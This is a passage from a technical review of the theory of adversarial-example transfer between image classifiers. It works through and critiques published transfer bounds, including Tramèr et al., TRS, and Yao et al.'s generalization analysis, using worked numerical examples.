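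Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' *decision boundaries*, the surfaces where a model's answer changes. They moved away from a digit in a straight line until each model changed its answer, and compared the two distances. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit. This held whether the line led toward an adversarial example, the nearest digit of another class or a random input. In the adversarial direction, the average distance to a neural network's boundary was 1.64, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 away from it. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63. Even then, the distance and the gap add up to 2.27, less than half the perturbation length of 5, so an attack that overshoots the first boundary will often cross the second. Support vector machines were an exception. When one served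 as the surrogate, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger, which Tramèr and colleagues attributed to how their implementation handled several classes.

Each of these measurements starts from a single input. Liu and Canu (2025) write in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space* that research on adversarial directions has mostly studied individual examples. Tramèr and colleagues' main theorem, however, is about a perturbation along the same line for every input.

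### When the data guarantee transfer

An attacker can shift every 3 in a collection toward the average 7, and every 7 toward the average 3, without consulting a model. The theorem gives conditions under which this shift must fool a classifier.

It covers any classifier with two classes that has the form f(x) = w · φ(x) + b. Here φ turns the picture into a list of features, and w holds the weights on those features. In a linear model φ changes nothing, and in a neural network it stands for every layer except the last. Two things have to be true. The weights must point partly along the difference between the class averages in feature space, with a cosine Δ above zero. The shift must also move the features mainly along that difference. If it moves them p times half the difference toward the other class, and q times that distance sideways, the published condition is that on average

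p ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · |q|.

If the classifier's error rate is also small compared with Δ, it misclassifies shifted inputs with positive probability. A mistake in the proof makes the condition too easy to meet. A unit vector with component Δ in one direction can have a perpendicular component as large as √(1 − Δ²), but the proof uses 1 − Δ as the maximum. For a classifier with Δ = 0.51, the factor in front of |q| should be 1.69 instead of 0.96.

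In experiments on images of the digits 3 and 7, a shift of length 4 lowered the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%. A quadratic model, which also uses products of pairs of pixels, fell from 99.3% to 51%, and a fully connected network fell from 99.3% to 43%. Tramèr and colleagues report that all three met the published condition. The error doesn't affect the linear model, because its features never move sideways, but the other two would need to be checked again. A convolutional network did not meet the condition but still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits.

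Two accurate but fragile models don't always share their weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by changing two pixels in the center of each digit. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, because each pixel is positive about as often in one class as in the other. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and use the sign of the product to tell the digits apart. On ordinary digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between the two kinds of model. After the change, small perturbations still fooled each model, but those that worked on one did not work on the other. To fool both, an attacker had to add the two perturbations together.

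An ensemble attack on this pair would therefore have to combine two unrelated perturbations to succeed. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves this way. Their theorem also guarantees only that some shifted inputs will fool the classifier, and gives no number.

### A lower bound on the probability of transfer

In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues set limits on the probability itself. Their bounds apply to any surrogate F and target G that meet some conditions on their losses. The untargeted version needs these definitions, where ℓ is a model's loss, y is the true label and δ is a perturbation of length at most ε:

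- Transfer: T = 1 if F and G both label x correctly and both mislabel x + δ. Otherwise T = 0.
- Error rates: η_F and η_G are the shares of clean inputs that the two models get wrong.
- Effectiveness: the attack fools the surrogate with probability at least 1 − α.
- Gradient similarity: the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients at the same input. S_min and S_max are its lowest and highest values over all inputs and labels.
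- Smoothness: both models satisfy ‖∇ℓ(x₁, y) − ∇ℓ(x₂, y)‖ ≤ β‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of inputs. A small β means that the gradient changes slowly.

The lower bound is then

Pr(T = 1) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] / (ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_G)] · √(2 − 2S_min).

The constants c_F and c_G describe how far a perturbation must move along each model's gradient. Let m be the lowest loss that a model gives to any wrong label on the perturbed input. For the surrogate, c_F is the smallest value of (m − ℓ(x, y) − βε²/2) / ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖ over all clean inputs. For the target, c_G is the largest value of the same expression with +βε²/2 in place of −βε²/2.

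The proof starts with a Taylor expansion, which estimates the loss at the perturbed input from the loss and gradient at the clean one. Smoothness keeps the error within βε²/2, so whenever the surrogate fails, the perturbation's component along the surrogate's gradient must be at least c_F. The target must fail if the perturbation's component along the target's gradient exceeds c_G.

The cosine connects the two models. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine S lie √(2 − 2S) apart, so a perturbation of length ε can fall short along the target's gradient by at most ε√(2 − 2S) compared with its reach along the surrogate's. With probability at least 1 − α, it therefore goes at least

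K = c_F − ε√(2 − 2S_min)

along the target's gradient. K may be smaller than c_G, and Markov's inequality has to cover the gap. By this inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds a level t with probability at most its average divided by t. Yang and colleagues apply it to the difference between ε and the distance the perturbation goes along the target's gradient. That difference averages at most ε(1 + α) − K(1 − α). Dividing by ε − c_G limits the probability that the target survives, and subtracting this, α and the two error rates from 1 gives the bound.

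More similar gradients raise the bound. Yang and colleagues summarize it as C − k√(1 − S_min), with C and k both positive, reasoning that c_G is small and the attack nearly always fools the surrogate. But if c_F and c_G are both zero, C equals −2α − η_F − η_G, which is never positive. With α and both error rates at 0.05, the bound is −0.20 for identical gradients and −1.54 for perpendicular ones. Both bounds hold trivially, since a probability can't be negative.

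Other values of c_F and c_G rarely help. If the attack fools the surrogate but not the target on even one clean input, the perturbation on that input goes at least K along the target's gradient, because the surrogate failed, and at most c_G, because the target didn't. K is therefore at most c_G, so the step with Markov's inequality subtracts at least 1 − α, the entire contribution from the attack's success on the surrogate. The untargeted lower bound can therefore rise above zero only if the target fails every time the surrogate does. The targeted bound has the same form with some signs reversed, and it never rises above zero if the attack works on the surrogate at all.

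The lower bound is thus vacuous in ordinary cases, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) later adapted it in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* to guide the choice of surrogate models.

### An upper bound, worked through with numbers

The upper bound limits how often an attack can transfer. It needs three more quantities. B is the greatest length that either model's loss gradient reaches, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives to any wrong label on any clean input. The average losses on clean inputs are ξ_F and ξ_G, which *TRS* calls empirical risks. The bound is

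Pr(T = 1) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / D, where D = ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²,

and it applies only if D is above zero.

A perturbation can't align fully with two gradients unless they point the same way. If the angle between them is θ, the perturbation must make an angle of at least θ/2 with at least one of them. By the half-angle formula, to first order, it then raises that model's loss on the true label by at most εB√((1 + S_max)/2) and lowers its loss on a wrong label by at most εB. Curvature adds at most βε²/2 to each change. For the model to predict the wrong label, its loss on the true label must have been at least D on the clean input. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most ξ/D for each model. The bound adds the two probabilities because either model could be the one whose gradient is less aligned with the perturbation.

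Suppose each model has an average clean loss of 0.05, with ℓ_min = 1, ε = 0.1 and B = 2.

| Highest gradient similarity | β | D | Upper bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.590 | 16.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.649 | 15.4% |
| 0 | 30 | 0.359 | 27.9% |

Making the gradients perpendicular lowers the limit by only 1.5 percentage points. A rise in β from 1 to 30 adds 12.5.

In the original work, greater gradient similarity raises both the upper and lower bounds on transfer. Yao and colleagues reverse this in their summary, where less similar gradients improve transfer. Smoother models lower the upper bound and raise the lower one. Yang and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of smooth models with dissimilar gradients as a defense.

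A higher upper bound on transfer doesn't mean that more transfer occurs. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) use a version of the bound with separate constants for each model to argue that less smooth targets resist transfer better. The bound alone doesn't establish this, because a less smooth target raises it unless the gradients also become less similar, which they say tends to happen. In their experiments, training with a lower learning rate, which tends to produce a less smooth model, did improve robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%.

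A more basic problem is that, with the figures above, the argument behind the upper bound gives a tighter limit when applied to one model alone. Any attack within the budget can fool that model at a rate of at most ξ / (ℓ_min − 2εB − βε²), which is 8.5% at β = 1. An attack can't transfer more often than it fools the surrogate, so this also limits transfer. It is lower than both 16.9% and 15.4%, and it doesn't use the gradients' similarity. At β = 30, the one-model limit is 16.7%, compared with 27.9% for two models.

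The example therefore describes models that withstand more than 91% of direct attacks when β is 1. Real surrogates are far weaker, and the ten-step attack by Dong and colleagues fooled its own surrogate every time. If ℓ_min is 0.46 instead of 1, the one-model limit reaches 100%, so the theory allows a direct attack that always works. Similarity still matters in this case, because the two-model limit is 92% for perpendicular gradients and there is no limit for identical ones. But even perpendicular gradients give only a weak guarantee, that at least 8% of attacks will fail.

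### Why perpendicular gradients do not prevent transfer

Yang and colleagues illustrate the role of smoothness with two decision boundaries that lie very close together but are "orthogonal almost everywhere". Two zigzag lines across a page can form such a pair. Each line rises at 45 degrees for a hundredth of an inch, falls at 45 degrees for the next hundredth, and so on. One rises wherever the other falls, so the gradients of the two models are perpendicular almost everywhere. But the lines are never more than a hundredth of an inch apart, so an input that starts an inch below them and moves up by slightly more than an inch crosses both.

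The attacker doesn't need to know about the second line. Suppose the first model's gradient points up and to the right at 45 degrees. A long enough step in that direction also crosses both lines, even though the step is perpendicular to the second model's gradient at the starting point. This is possible because the local gradient reflects only one short segment of the zigzag, and the attack depends on where the whole line runs. Something similar may explain why Liu and colleagues' adversarial examples transferred despite nearly perpendicular gradients.

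A limit on β rules out this case because each gradient turns 90 degrees within a hundredth of an inch. At the sharp corners it turns instantly, which no finite β allows. If two models are smooth and their gradients are perpendicular, the gradients stay close to perpendicular over some distance, so a short step along one has little effect on the other model's loss. Whether that distance covers the attack's full step depends on the perturbation budget.

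### Attacks that barely shift the data

Yang and colleagues also prove a result that uses no gradients. It concerns attacks that change the overall distribution of inputs very little. They measure the change by *total variation distance*, ρ, the largest difference that the attack makes to the probability of any set of inputs. Suppose there are two classes, each model errs on at most a share η of clean inputs, and the attack fools the surrogate with probability at least 1 − α. It then fools the target with probability at least

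1 − α − 2η − ρ.

If two models are each wrong on at most η of clean inputs, they disagree on at most 2η of them, because at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree. The attack can raise the rate of disagreement by at most ρ. When the surrogate gives the wrong answer and the target agrees with it, the target is wrong too. Yang and colleagues conclude that we should expect successful transfer in practice, because people prefer accurate classifiers.

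An attack that leaves the true labels unchanged, as adversarial examples are supposed to, can't both succeed often and keep ρ small. The set of inputs that the surrogate mislabels contains a clean input with probability at most η and an attacked input with probability at least 1 − α, so ρ must be at least 1 − α − η. If the surrogate errs on 2% of clean inputs and the attack fools it 95% of the time, ρ is at least 0.93. The guarantee for the target is then at most 0.95 − 0.04 − 0.93, or −2%. A change too small for a person to see can still be a large change in the distribution of inputs, because it moves nearly every picture into a region that clean pictures seldom occupy.

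### How well the assumptions fit real networks

The gradient bounds use the extreme values of similarity over all inputs and labels. If the two gradients point the same way at even one input, S_max equals 1, and the upper bound is the same as if the models' gradients were identical, however different they are elsewhere. Measurements of typical gradients, such as those by Liu and colleagues, can't be put into the formulas. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues therefore use the average similarity, which they can estimate from a sample, but their version of the lower bound still contains the minimum.

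ℓ_min is an extreme as well. In the example, with perpendicular gradients and β = 1, D is positive only if ℓ_min is above 0.35. Neither model may then give a wrong label more than about 70% probability on any clean input. A single confident mistake breaks the condition, and large classifiers make many.

Smoothness also has to hold everywhere, which is a problem for the ReLU networks that many researchers attack. The gradient of such a network generally jumps at the border between two linear regions, so no finite β exists. Zhang and colleagues replace β with the curvature of the loss at the data points, which they can measure. But the Taylor expansion depends on the curvature along the whole path from the clean input to the perturbed one. For a ReLU network, measuring only at the data points misses the jumps along that path.

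The usual budgets for image attacks are also too large for the upper bound to apply. Changing each of about 150,000 pixel values by 16/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 24. At that length, with ℓ_min = 1 and perpendicular gradients, the bound applies only if no gradient is longer than about 0.024. It also requires β to be below 0.002, even if the gradients are negligible.

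Finally, the bounds allow for only one surrogate, though an attack on the average loss of several can fit if that average is treated as the loss of a single model. Suppose four surrogates have equally long, mutually perpendicular gradients, each with a cosine of 0.03 to the target's. Averaging the gradients doubles the cosine to 0.06. If every input were like this and the other figures from the example stayed the same, going from one surrogate to four would raise the upper bound only from 15.47% to 15.52%. But in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the same change more than doubled the success rate on ViT.

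## Can success against unseen models be treated as generalization?

The bounds for pairs of models give an attacker almost no reason to use four surrogates instead of one. Another theory starts from Dong and colleagues' comparison between crafting an adversarial example and training a model. A trained model *generalizes* if it does well on data it was not trained on, and statisticians have worked out in detail when good performance on a sample carries over to new cases. If an adversarial example is like a trained model, their results might also show when an attack transfers to new models.

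### Training a picture on a set of models

Building an ensemble attack resembles training a network, with the roles of pictures and networks swapped. The attacker adjusts the pixels of one picture until the average loss over several fixed surrogate networks is high, whereas a developer adjusts a network's weights until its average loss over a fixed set of pictures is low.

| Training a classifier | Crafting an ensemble attack |
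|---|---|
| Adjustable weights | Adjustable pixel values |
| Training pictures | Surrogate models |
| New pictures | Target models |
| Limits on the size of the weights | Perturbation budget |
| Overfitting to the training pictures | Overfitting to the surrogates |

An ensemble attack's success rate on its surrogates is therefore like a training score, and its success rate on a held-out model is like a test score. Dong and colleagues' strongest attack fooled its three surrogates 99.6% of the time and the held-out Inception-v3 87.9% of the time. When they attacked six surrogates and held out an Inception-ResNet-v2 that its developers had trained on adversarial examples, the rates were 99.7% and 23.3%, a gap that a statistician would recognize as severe overfitting.

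Researchers soon borrowed more techniques from training. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) adapted an optimizer that evaluates the gradient one step ahead. It also computed each perturbation over several rescaled copies of the image to avoid "overfitting" the surrogate. Both changes improved transfer. This is some evidence for the analogy between transfer and generalization, although the techniques could help training and attacks for different reasons.

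The analogy also shows how little data an attacker has. ImageNet has more than a million training pictures, while the attacker in Wang and colleagues' benchmark has four surrogates. The attacker can adjust about 150,000 pixel values, which is like training a model with 150,000 parameters on four examples. With so many values to adjust, the basic ensemble attack would be expected to fool the surrogates, and it fooled each one at least 99.4% of the time. How often it also fooled unseen transformers is more surprising.

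### Two risks and the gap between them

Yao and colleagues turned the analogy into mathematics. They assume a population of models, described by a probability distribution, from which both the surrogates and the target come. For an input x with true label y, they define two averages of the loss ℓ:

- *population risk*, L_P(x): the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over every model f in the population;
- *empirical risk*, L_E(x): the average of ℓ(fᵢ(x), y) over the N surrogates f₁ to f_N.

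The word "risk" comes from learning theory, where lower is better, but an attacker wants both risks to be high. The ideal adversarial example, x\*, has the highest population risk of any input within the perturbation budget. The attacker can't compute that risk and instead submits x, the input with the highest empirical risk. The *transferability error* is the resulting loss of effectiveness:

TE(x) = L_P(x\*) − L_P(x).

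The error can't be negative, because no input within the budget has a higher population risk than x\*. Researchers can estimate an example's population risk by trying it on many models. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) did something similar, testing adversarial examples from two similarly trained surrogates on 100 target models.

The four linear classifiers from the first example, A to D, can serve as a small population in which each model is equally likely. Lowering both features by 0.5 gives the highest population risk, 1.123. An attacker who has only A lowers the first feature and raises the second. The empirical risk is then 1.701, but the population risk is 1.016, about 0.11 below the maximum, and this shortfall is the transferability error. An attacker who has both A and B lowers both features by 0.5, so the error is zero.

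The attack fails against D even with zero transferability error, because that error measures how far an example falls short of the best one available, and the best one may not fool every model. For example, if the perturbation budget is zero, the original image is the only input available, so the error is zero but the attack is useless.

To limit the error, Yao and colleagues use the fact that x has the highest empirical risk within the budget. The difference L_E(x) − L_E(x\*) is therefore zero or more, and adding it to the error can't make the total smaller:

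TE(x) ≤ L_P(x\*) − L_P(x) + L_E(x) − L_E(x\*)

= [L_P(x\*) − L_E(x\*)] + [L_E(x) − L_P(x)].

Each bracket is a gap between the two risks at a single input. The error is therefore at most twice the largest gap at any input:

TE(x) ≤ 2 · max |L_P − L_E|.

This step loses some precision. For the attacker who has only A, the gap at the submitted input is 1.701 − 1.016 = 0.685, so the limit is at least 1.37, more than ten times the actual error. The proof also assumes that the attack finds the highest empirical risk. A real attack takes a limited number of gradient steps and may not reach it, in which case the shortfall must be added to the limit.

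### Can one picture meet random demands?

If the two risks are close at every allowed input, an attacker can't overfit. How close they are depends on how freely the attacker can choose different outcomes for different surrogates. Yao and colleagues measure this freedom with a version of *Rademacher complexity*, which in ordinary learning theory measures how well a class of models can fit random labels.

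Imagine flipping a coin for each surrogate. Heads (σᵢ = +1) means that the attacker must make the surrogate's loss high, and tails (σᵢ = −1) means that the attacker must keep it low. The attacker then looks for the one input that best meets all these demands. The *ensemble Rademacher complexity* is the attacker's average score over all possible coin flips:

R_N = average over σ of [ max over x of (1/N) Σ σᵢ ℓ(fᵢ(x), y) ].

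Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. If each pattern of demands has an allowed input that meets it perfectly, R_N is ½. An attacker with that much freedom could exploit a separate flaw in each surrogate. If every surrogate instead classifies every allowed input correctly with no loss, R_N is zero. Yao and colleagues point out that this doesn't help the attacker, because no allowed input would fool the surrogates.

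For linear surrogates, a short calculation shows how R_N falls as the ensemble grows. Let surrogate i compute the score wᵢ · x, with weights of length at most C and inputs of length at most B. If the loss never changes faster than the score, a standard inequality allows the score to replace the loss. Then:

R_N ≤ average of max (1/N) Σ σᵢ wᵢ · x

= (B/N) · average of ‖Σ σᵢwᵢ‖

≤ (B/N) · √(average of ‖Σ σᵢwᵢ‖²)

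= (B/N) · √(Σ ‖wᵢ‖²)

≤ BC/√N.

The second line holds because the best x points in the direction of the signed sum of the weights. The third holds because an average is never larger than the square root of the average of the squares. In the fourth, the products of different surrogates' weights average to zero because σᵢσⱼ is +1 as often as −1. Random signs make the weights partly cancel, so their sum grows like √N instead of N.

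The limit can be tightened because the attacker searches only near the original picture. That picture is the same for every pattern of signs, so it contributes zero on average and only the perturbation matters. The Euclidean budget ε can therefore replace B, giving εC/√N. At the usual budget for ImageNet pictures, ε is about 24, compared with up to 388 for B.

Yao and colleagues also give a limit for fully connected networks with l layers:

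R_N ≤ (√(2l · ln 2) + 1) · BT/√N.

T is the product, across layers, of the largest weight norm among the surrogates, where a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The published proof treats the surrogates as if they shared the same weights in each layer. The result doesn't depend on that, because a more general form of the inequality for replacing losses with scores gives √2 · BT/√N when their weights differ.

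These limits are far too large to use as estimates. If each of 16 layers has a value of 5, T is more than 150 billion, although R_N can't exceed ½ when the loss lies between 0 and 1. The formula shows that complexity eventually falls as N grows, but it gives no useful figure for four surrogates.

"Complexity" also changes meaning between the two sides of the analogy. In their ICML talk slides, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) match more data with more surrogates and independent data with diverse surrogates, and they list "less complexity" on both sides. In learning theory, complexity refers to the models that training chooses among. An attack chooses among images, so the natural counterpart of less complexity is a smaller perturbation budget. The surrogates correspond to the data, so using simpler surrogates is closer to training on simpler data. The difference does not show in the linear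 formula because B and C appear only as a product.

### The main bound and the cost of dependence

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and β. For any α > 1, let γ = α/(α − 1). Yao and colleagues' main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of surrogates,

TE(x) ≤ 4R_N + √[ (18γβ²/N) · ln( 2^(2 + 1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ ) ].

The complexity term, 4R_N, measures how freely the attacker can overfit. The square-root term allows for an unlucky draw of surrogates. H measures how dependent the surrogates are and equals 1 if they are independent.

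The proof relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which implies that a quantity depending on N independent items is unlikely to be far from its average if replacing any one item changes it only slightly. Replacing one surrogate changes the empirical risk by at most β/N, so the largest amount by which L_P exceeds L_E is probably no more than its average plus a margin s. That average is at most twice the average complexity. The proof shows this by comparing the surrogates with a second, imaginary set and randomly swapping members between the two, which produces the random signs in R_N. Applying McDiarmid's inequality again shows that the average complexity is at most the actual R_N plus s.

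The gap in this direction is therefore at most 2(R_N + s) + s, or 2R_N + 3s. The same argument gives the same bound on the largest amount by which L_E exceeds L_P, so the two bounds add up to 4R_N + 6s, where 6s is the sampling term.

McDiarmid's inequality requires independence, which Yao and colleagues consider unrealistic for surrogates. Networks trained for similar tasks tend to get the same easy pictures right and the same difficult ones wrong. They therefore use a result by Esposito and Mondelli (2023), in *Concentration without Independence via Information Measures*, which treats dependent items as if they were independent and multiplies the probability of a large deviation by a correction. Let P be the actual joint distribution of the surrogates. Let Q be the distribution in which each surrogate has the same probabilities as before but is independent of the others. The correction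 is based on the *Hellinger integral*:

H = average under Q of (P/Q)^α.

It follows that P(E) ≤ Q(E)^(1/γ) · H^(1/α) for any event E. An outcome that would be very unlikely with independent surrogates therefore stays unlikely, provided H isn't too large. The proof must also take its averages under Q, because swapping single members between the two sets is valid only if the surrogates are independent. Yao and colleagues write these averages under P, but the argument works once Q replaces P.

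H can be very large when the surrogates are exact copies of one another. Suppose the population has t equally likely models, and the attacker draws one and copies it until there are N surrogates. With α = 2, H is t^(N − 1). Its logarithm grows in proportion to N, which cancels the division by N in the sampling term. With ten possible models and β = 1, the term approaches 6.4 rather than zero as the attacker adds copies. This is reasonable because copies add no information about the population. In general, the sampling term shrinks to zero only if ln H grows more slowly than N.

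Yao and colleagues illustrate the condition with surrogates that each have t possible parameter settings. They hold f(N) surrogates fixed and let the others vary freely, which gives H ≤ t^f(N) for α = 2. The bound then shrinks if f(N) grows like √N or ln N, but not if f(N) is a fixed share of N. This calculation doesn't match their description of the f(N) surrogates as key models from which the attacker samples the others. If the others are copies of f(N) independent key models, H is t^(N − f(N)), so having only a few key models makes the bound worse.

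Models can behave alike and still be independent in the sense that matters here. Suppose every model in the population misreads the same difficult pictures. Two surrogates chosen independently will agree on those pictures, but knowing which model was chosen first doesn't help predict which is chosen second, so H is 1.

Whether surrogates are independent therefore depends on how one defines the population. If it includes only networks trained on ImageNet, surrogates trained on ImageNet from separate random starts can count as independent draws. If it also includes networks trained on other photographs, the shared training set makes the surrogates dependent. In that case ln H grows in proportion to N and the bound stops shrinking. ImageNet networks alone, however many there are, cannot show how networks trained on different photographs would behave.

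Yao and colleagues give another version of the result that uses *mutual information*, I, instead of R_N. This is the amount one could learn about the particular surrogates by examining the adversarial example. It limits the average gap at the examples that the attack actually produces, instead of the largest gap at any input:

|average of (L_P − L_E)| ≤ 2β · TV + √[ (γβ²/2N) · (I + (ln H)/α) ].

TV is the total variation distance between P and Q. Any dependence is more damaging here because adding surrogates can't reduce TV. If two surrogates are dependent, the limit can't drop below the 2β · TV they already produce.

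With independent surrogates, β = 1 and very large α, the limit becomes √(I/2N). For four surrogates, it is below 1 only if the adversarial example carries less than about 11.5 bits of information about them. If an attack moves each of 150,000 pixel values up or down by the full budget, the example could carry as many as 150,000 bits. The actual amount could be much smaller, but it is hard to estimate for images with so many pixels.

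### How tight is the bound?

Attackers usually maximize the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, a loss with no upper limit. The theorem requires a bounded loss, so one has to cap this one or choose another, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With this 0-or-1 loss, β is 1 and the population risk is the attack success rate over the whole population. The transferability error is then a difference between two success rates, so it cannot exceed 1.

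The table shows only the sampling term, for δ = 0.05 and fully independent surrogates. In this case, the formula gives its smallest value when α is very large.

| Number of surrogates | Sampling term, α = 2 | Sampling term, α very large |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.52 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 3.08 | 2.25 |
| 92 | 1.36 | 0.996 |
| 171 | 0.998 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses four surrogates, and the largest ensemble in Yao and colleagues' own experiments has 18. The bound is vacuous at both sizes, even before adding the complexity term. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take more than 9,000 independent surrogates with the best α, and more than 17,000 with α = 2.

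The bound is also vacuous when transfer is perfect. Suppose all the models in the population compute the same function, and some but not all allowed inputs fool them. An attack on one surrogate then works equally well on every target, so the error is zero. But with 18 surrogates and α = 2, the complexity term is 0.37 and the full bound is 3.45.

Part of this looseness comes from the proof and is easy to remove if the surrogates are independent. One can apply McDiarmid's inequality once, to the sum of the two largest gaps, instead of four times. This sum changes by at most 2β/N when one surrogate changes, so the sampling term becomes β√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), which falls below 1 with six surrogates and is 0.58 with 18. The complexity term must then use the average of R_N over possible ensembles, which an attacker with only one ensemble can't measure directly. To keep the measured R_N, the attacker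 can apply the inequality once to the gaps minus 4R_N, but then needs 54 surrogates to bring the sampling term below 1.

The complexity term is harder to reduce. It reaches 2 when the attacker can meet every pattern of demands, and the bound gives no new information unless R_N is below ¼. Crawford and colleagues crafted examples not to transfer, and these fooled one network but not its four copies, so they met one pattern of demands on five surrogates. If attackers can meet most of the other patterns too, the bound will remain uninformative however much the sampling term improves. This would be easy to test on four surrogates, which have only 16 patterns.

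A held-out test gives far more information from the same number of models. Suppose an attacker finishes an adversarial example and then tests it on 18 new models drawn independently from the population. With 95% confidence, its success rate over the population is at least the observed rate minus 0.29. The theorem's guarantee has to hold for every input the attack might have chosen, whereas the test's only has to hold for one input chosen in advance. The test doesn't measure how much better the ideal example would have been, but an attacker usually cares more about the success rate.

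### What a vacuous bound can teach

The theorem shows that if the surrogates are independent and R_N shrinks as their number grows, the transferability error approaches zero. With enough surrogates, an attacker can't keep finding inputs that exploit a separate flaw in each one but fail against the rest of the population. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for the ensembles of four that attackers use.

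Trained networks raise much the same problem. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) showed that standard networks could fit randomly labeled training images almost perfectly. Their Rademacher complexity was therefore close to its maximum, which made the usual generalization bounds vacuous. Yet the same networks did well on new images when trained on the real labels.

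In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which a trained network generalizes well but any bound based on the largest gap over a set of possible networks is nearly vacuous, even if the set contains only networks that training is likely to produce. They also found that some published bounds grew with the number of training examples, while the actual error fell. If attacks behave similarly, bounding the gap at every allowed picture may be the wrong approach, because gradient attacks may never reach the pictures with the largest gaps.

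Other results are more encouraging. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy searched for a bound suited to a particular network and its data. The network had randomized weights and sorted handwritten digits into two groups. Their bound guaranteed an error of at most about 16%, and the actual error was about 3%. Zheng and colleagues apply the same family of methods, PAC-Bayes bounds, to transfer attacks and add a term for targets unlike the surrogates.

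A loose bound is a poor basis for practical advice. Going from four surrogates to 18 lowers the sampling term from 6.52 to 3.08, but the true error could rise from 0.1 to 0.2 without contradicting either figure. Yao and colleagues note, when discussing a bound from *TRS*, that a tighter upper bound only suggests that the quantity below it may be smaller, and that a looser one doesn't mean it will grow. The same caution applies to their own conclusion that transfer improves with more surrogates, less dependence between them and lower model complexity. The case for more surrogates is the strongest of the three because experiments had supported it for years before the theorem. Their separate analysis of diversity, which splits the population risk into two parts, doesn't rely on this bound.

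Following the advice can also put the target outside the theorem's scope, because the theorem assumes that the target and the surrogates come from the same population. An attacker who replaces large surrogates with small ones is now sampling from a population of small networks, so the tighter bound covers attacks on other small networks but not on a large one.

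## Does a more diverse set of surrogate models help?

Yao and colleagues advise attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. They base this advice on an exact formula instead of a bound, so the looseness of their main theorem doesn't affect it. The formula is correct, but the advice also depends on two further steps, and both are doubtful.

### Splitting the loss in two

The formula applies to squared loss. A model outputs a number f(x) for an input whose true label y is 1 or −1, and its loss is (f(x) − y)². Let f̄(x) be the average output over the whole population of models. Each model's error then has two parts:

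f − y = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring the right-hand side produces a cross term, 2(f − f̄)(f̄ − y). Its average over the population is zero, because the models' deviations from their own mean cancel out. What remains is

L_P(x) = (f̄(x) − y)² + variance of f(x).

The population risk is therefore the loss of the average prediction plus the prediction variance. Yao and colleagues call the first part "vulnerability" and the second "diversity". The transferability error is the highest possible risk minus both parts, so raising either one while the other stays fixed lowers the error.

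They acknowledge that an attacker can't maximize both risk and variance. If outputs must lie between −1 and 1, the highest possible risk is 4, which requires every model to output the wrong label with full confidence, so the variance is zero. The variance reaches its maximum of 1 when half the models output 1 and half output −1, but the risk is then only 2.

### From the formula to the advice

The variance in the formula describes how the whole population responds to one picture. Swapping one surrogate for another doesn't change the population, so it can change the variance only by producing a different picture. The formula doesn't show which surrogates lead to a picture with higher risk.

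Yao and colleagues also prove a version for the surrogates, which splits the empirical risk into the loss of the surrogates' average prediction and the variance among the surrogates. This variance does depend on the attacker's choice of surrogates. But a high empirical risk only means that the attack works on the surrogates, as ensemble attacks nearly always do.

A further version, for the loss that attackers normally use, allows a rough test of whether disagreement among surrogates is worth seeking. It splits the average of the surrogates' losses into the loss of a combined prediction and a measure of disagreement. The combined prediction is the geometric mean of the surrogates' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, and a little algebra shows that averaging the logits gives exactly the same prediction. So:

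average of the losses = loss from the averaged logits + disagreement.

Suppose that, in a task with two labels, one surrogate gives the true label a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.99. Their average loss is 1.16, and about 0.89 of that comes from their disagreement. This disagreement counts toward the objective when an attack targets the average loss, but not when it targets the averaged logits. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the attack on the averaged logits outperformed the attack on the average loss.

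The other doubtful step is treating a higher loss as a more successful attack. Yao and colleagues don't examine this step, but four small populations of models show the problem. The true label is 1, and a model is wrong if its output is negative.

| Outputs across the population | Loss of the average | Variance | Population risk | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All −0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 100% |
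| One quarter 1, three quarters −1 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 75% |
| All 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Three quarters 1, one quarter −1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 25% |

The first two populations have the same average output, −0.5. Disagreement raises the risk from 2.25 to 3, which lowers the transferability error, but a quarter of the models now give the right answer. The last two populations have an average output of 0.5, and the attack fools some models only because the models disagree.

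Variance therefore helps an attack that fails on the average model and can hurt one that succeeds. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean in one direction, makes this more general. If the average output m is negative, meaning the average model is wrong, and the variance is v, then at most v/(v + m²) of the models can still be right. For m = −0.5, that limit is 75% when v is 0.75 but only 17% when v is 0.05, so an attacker who has already fooled the average model should prefer low variance.

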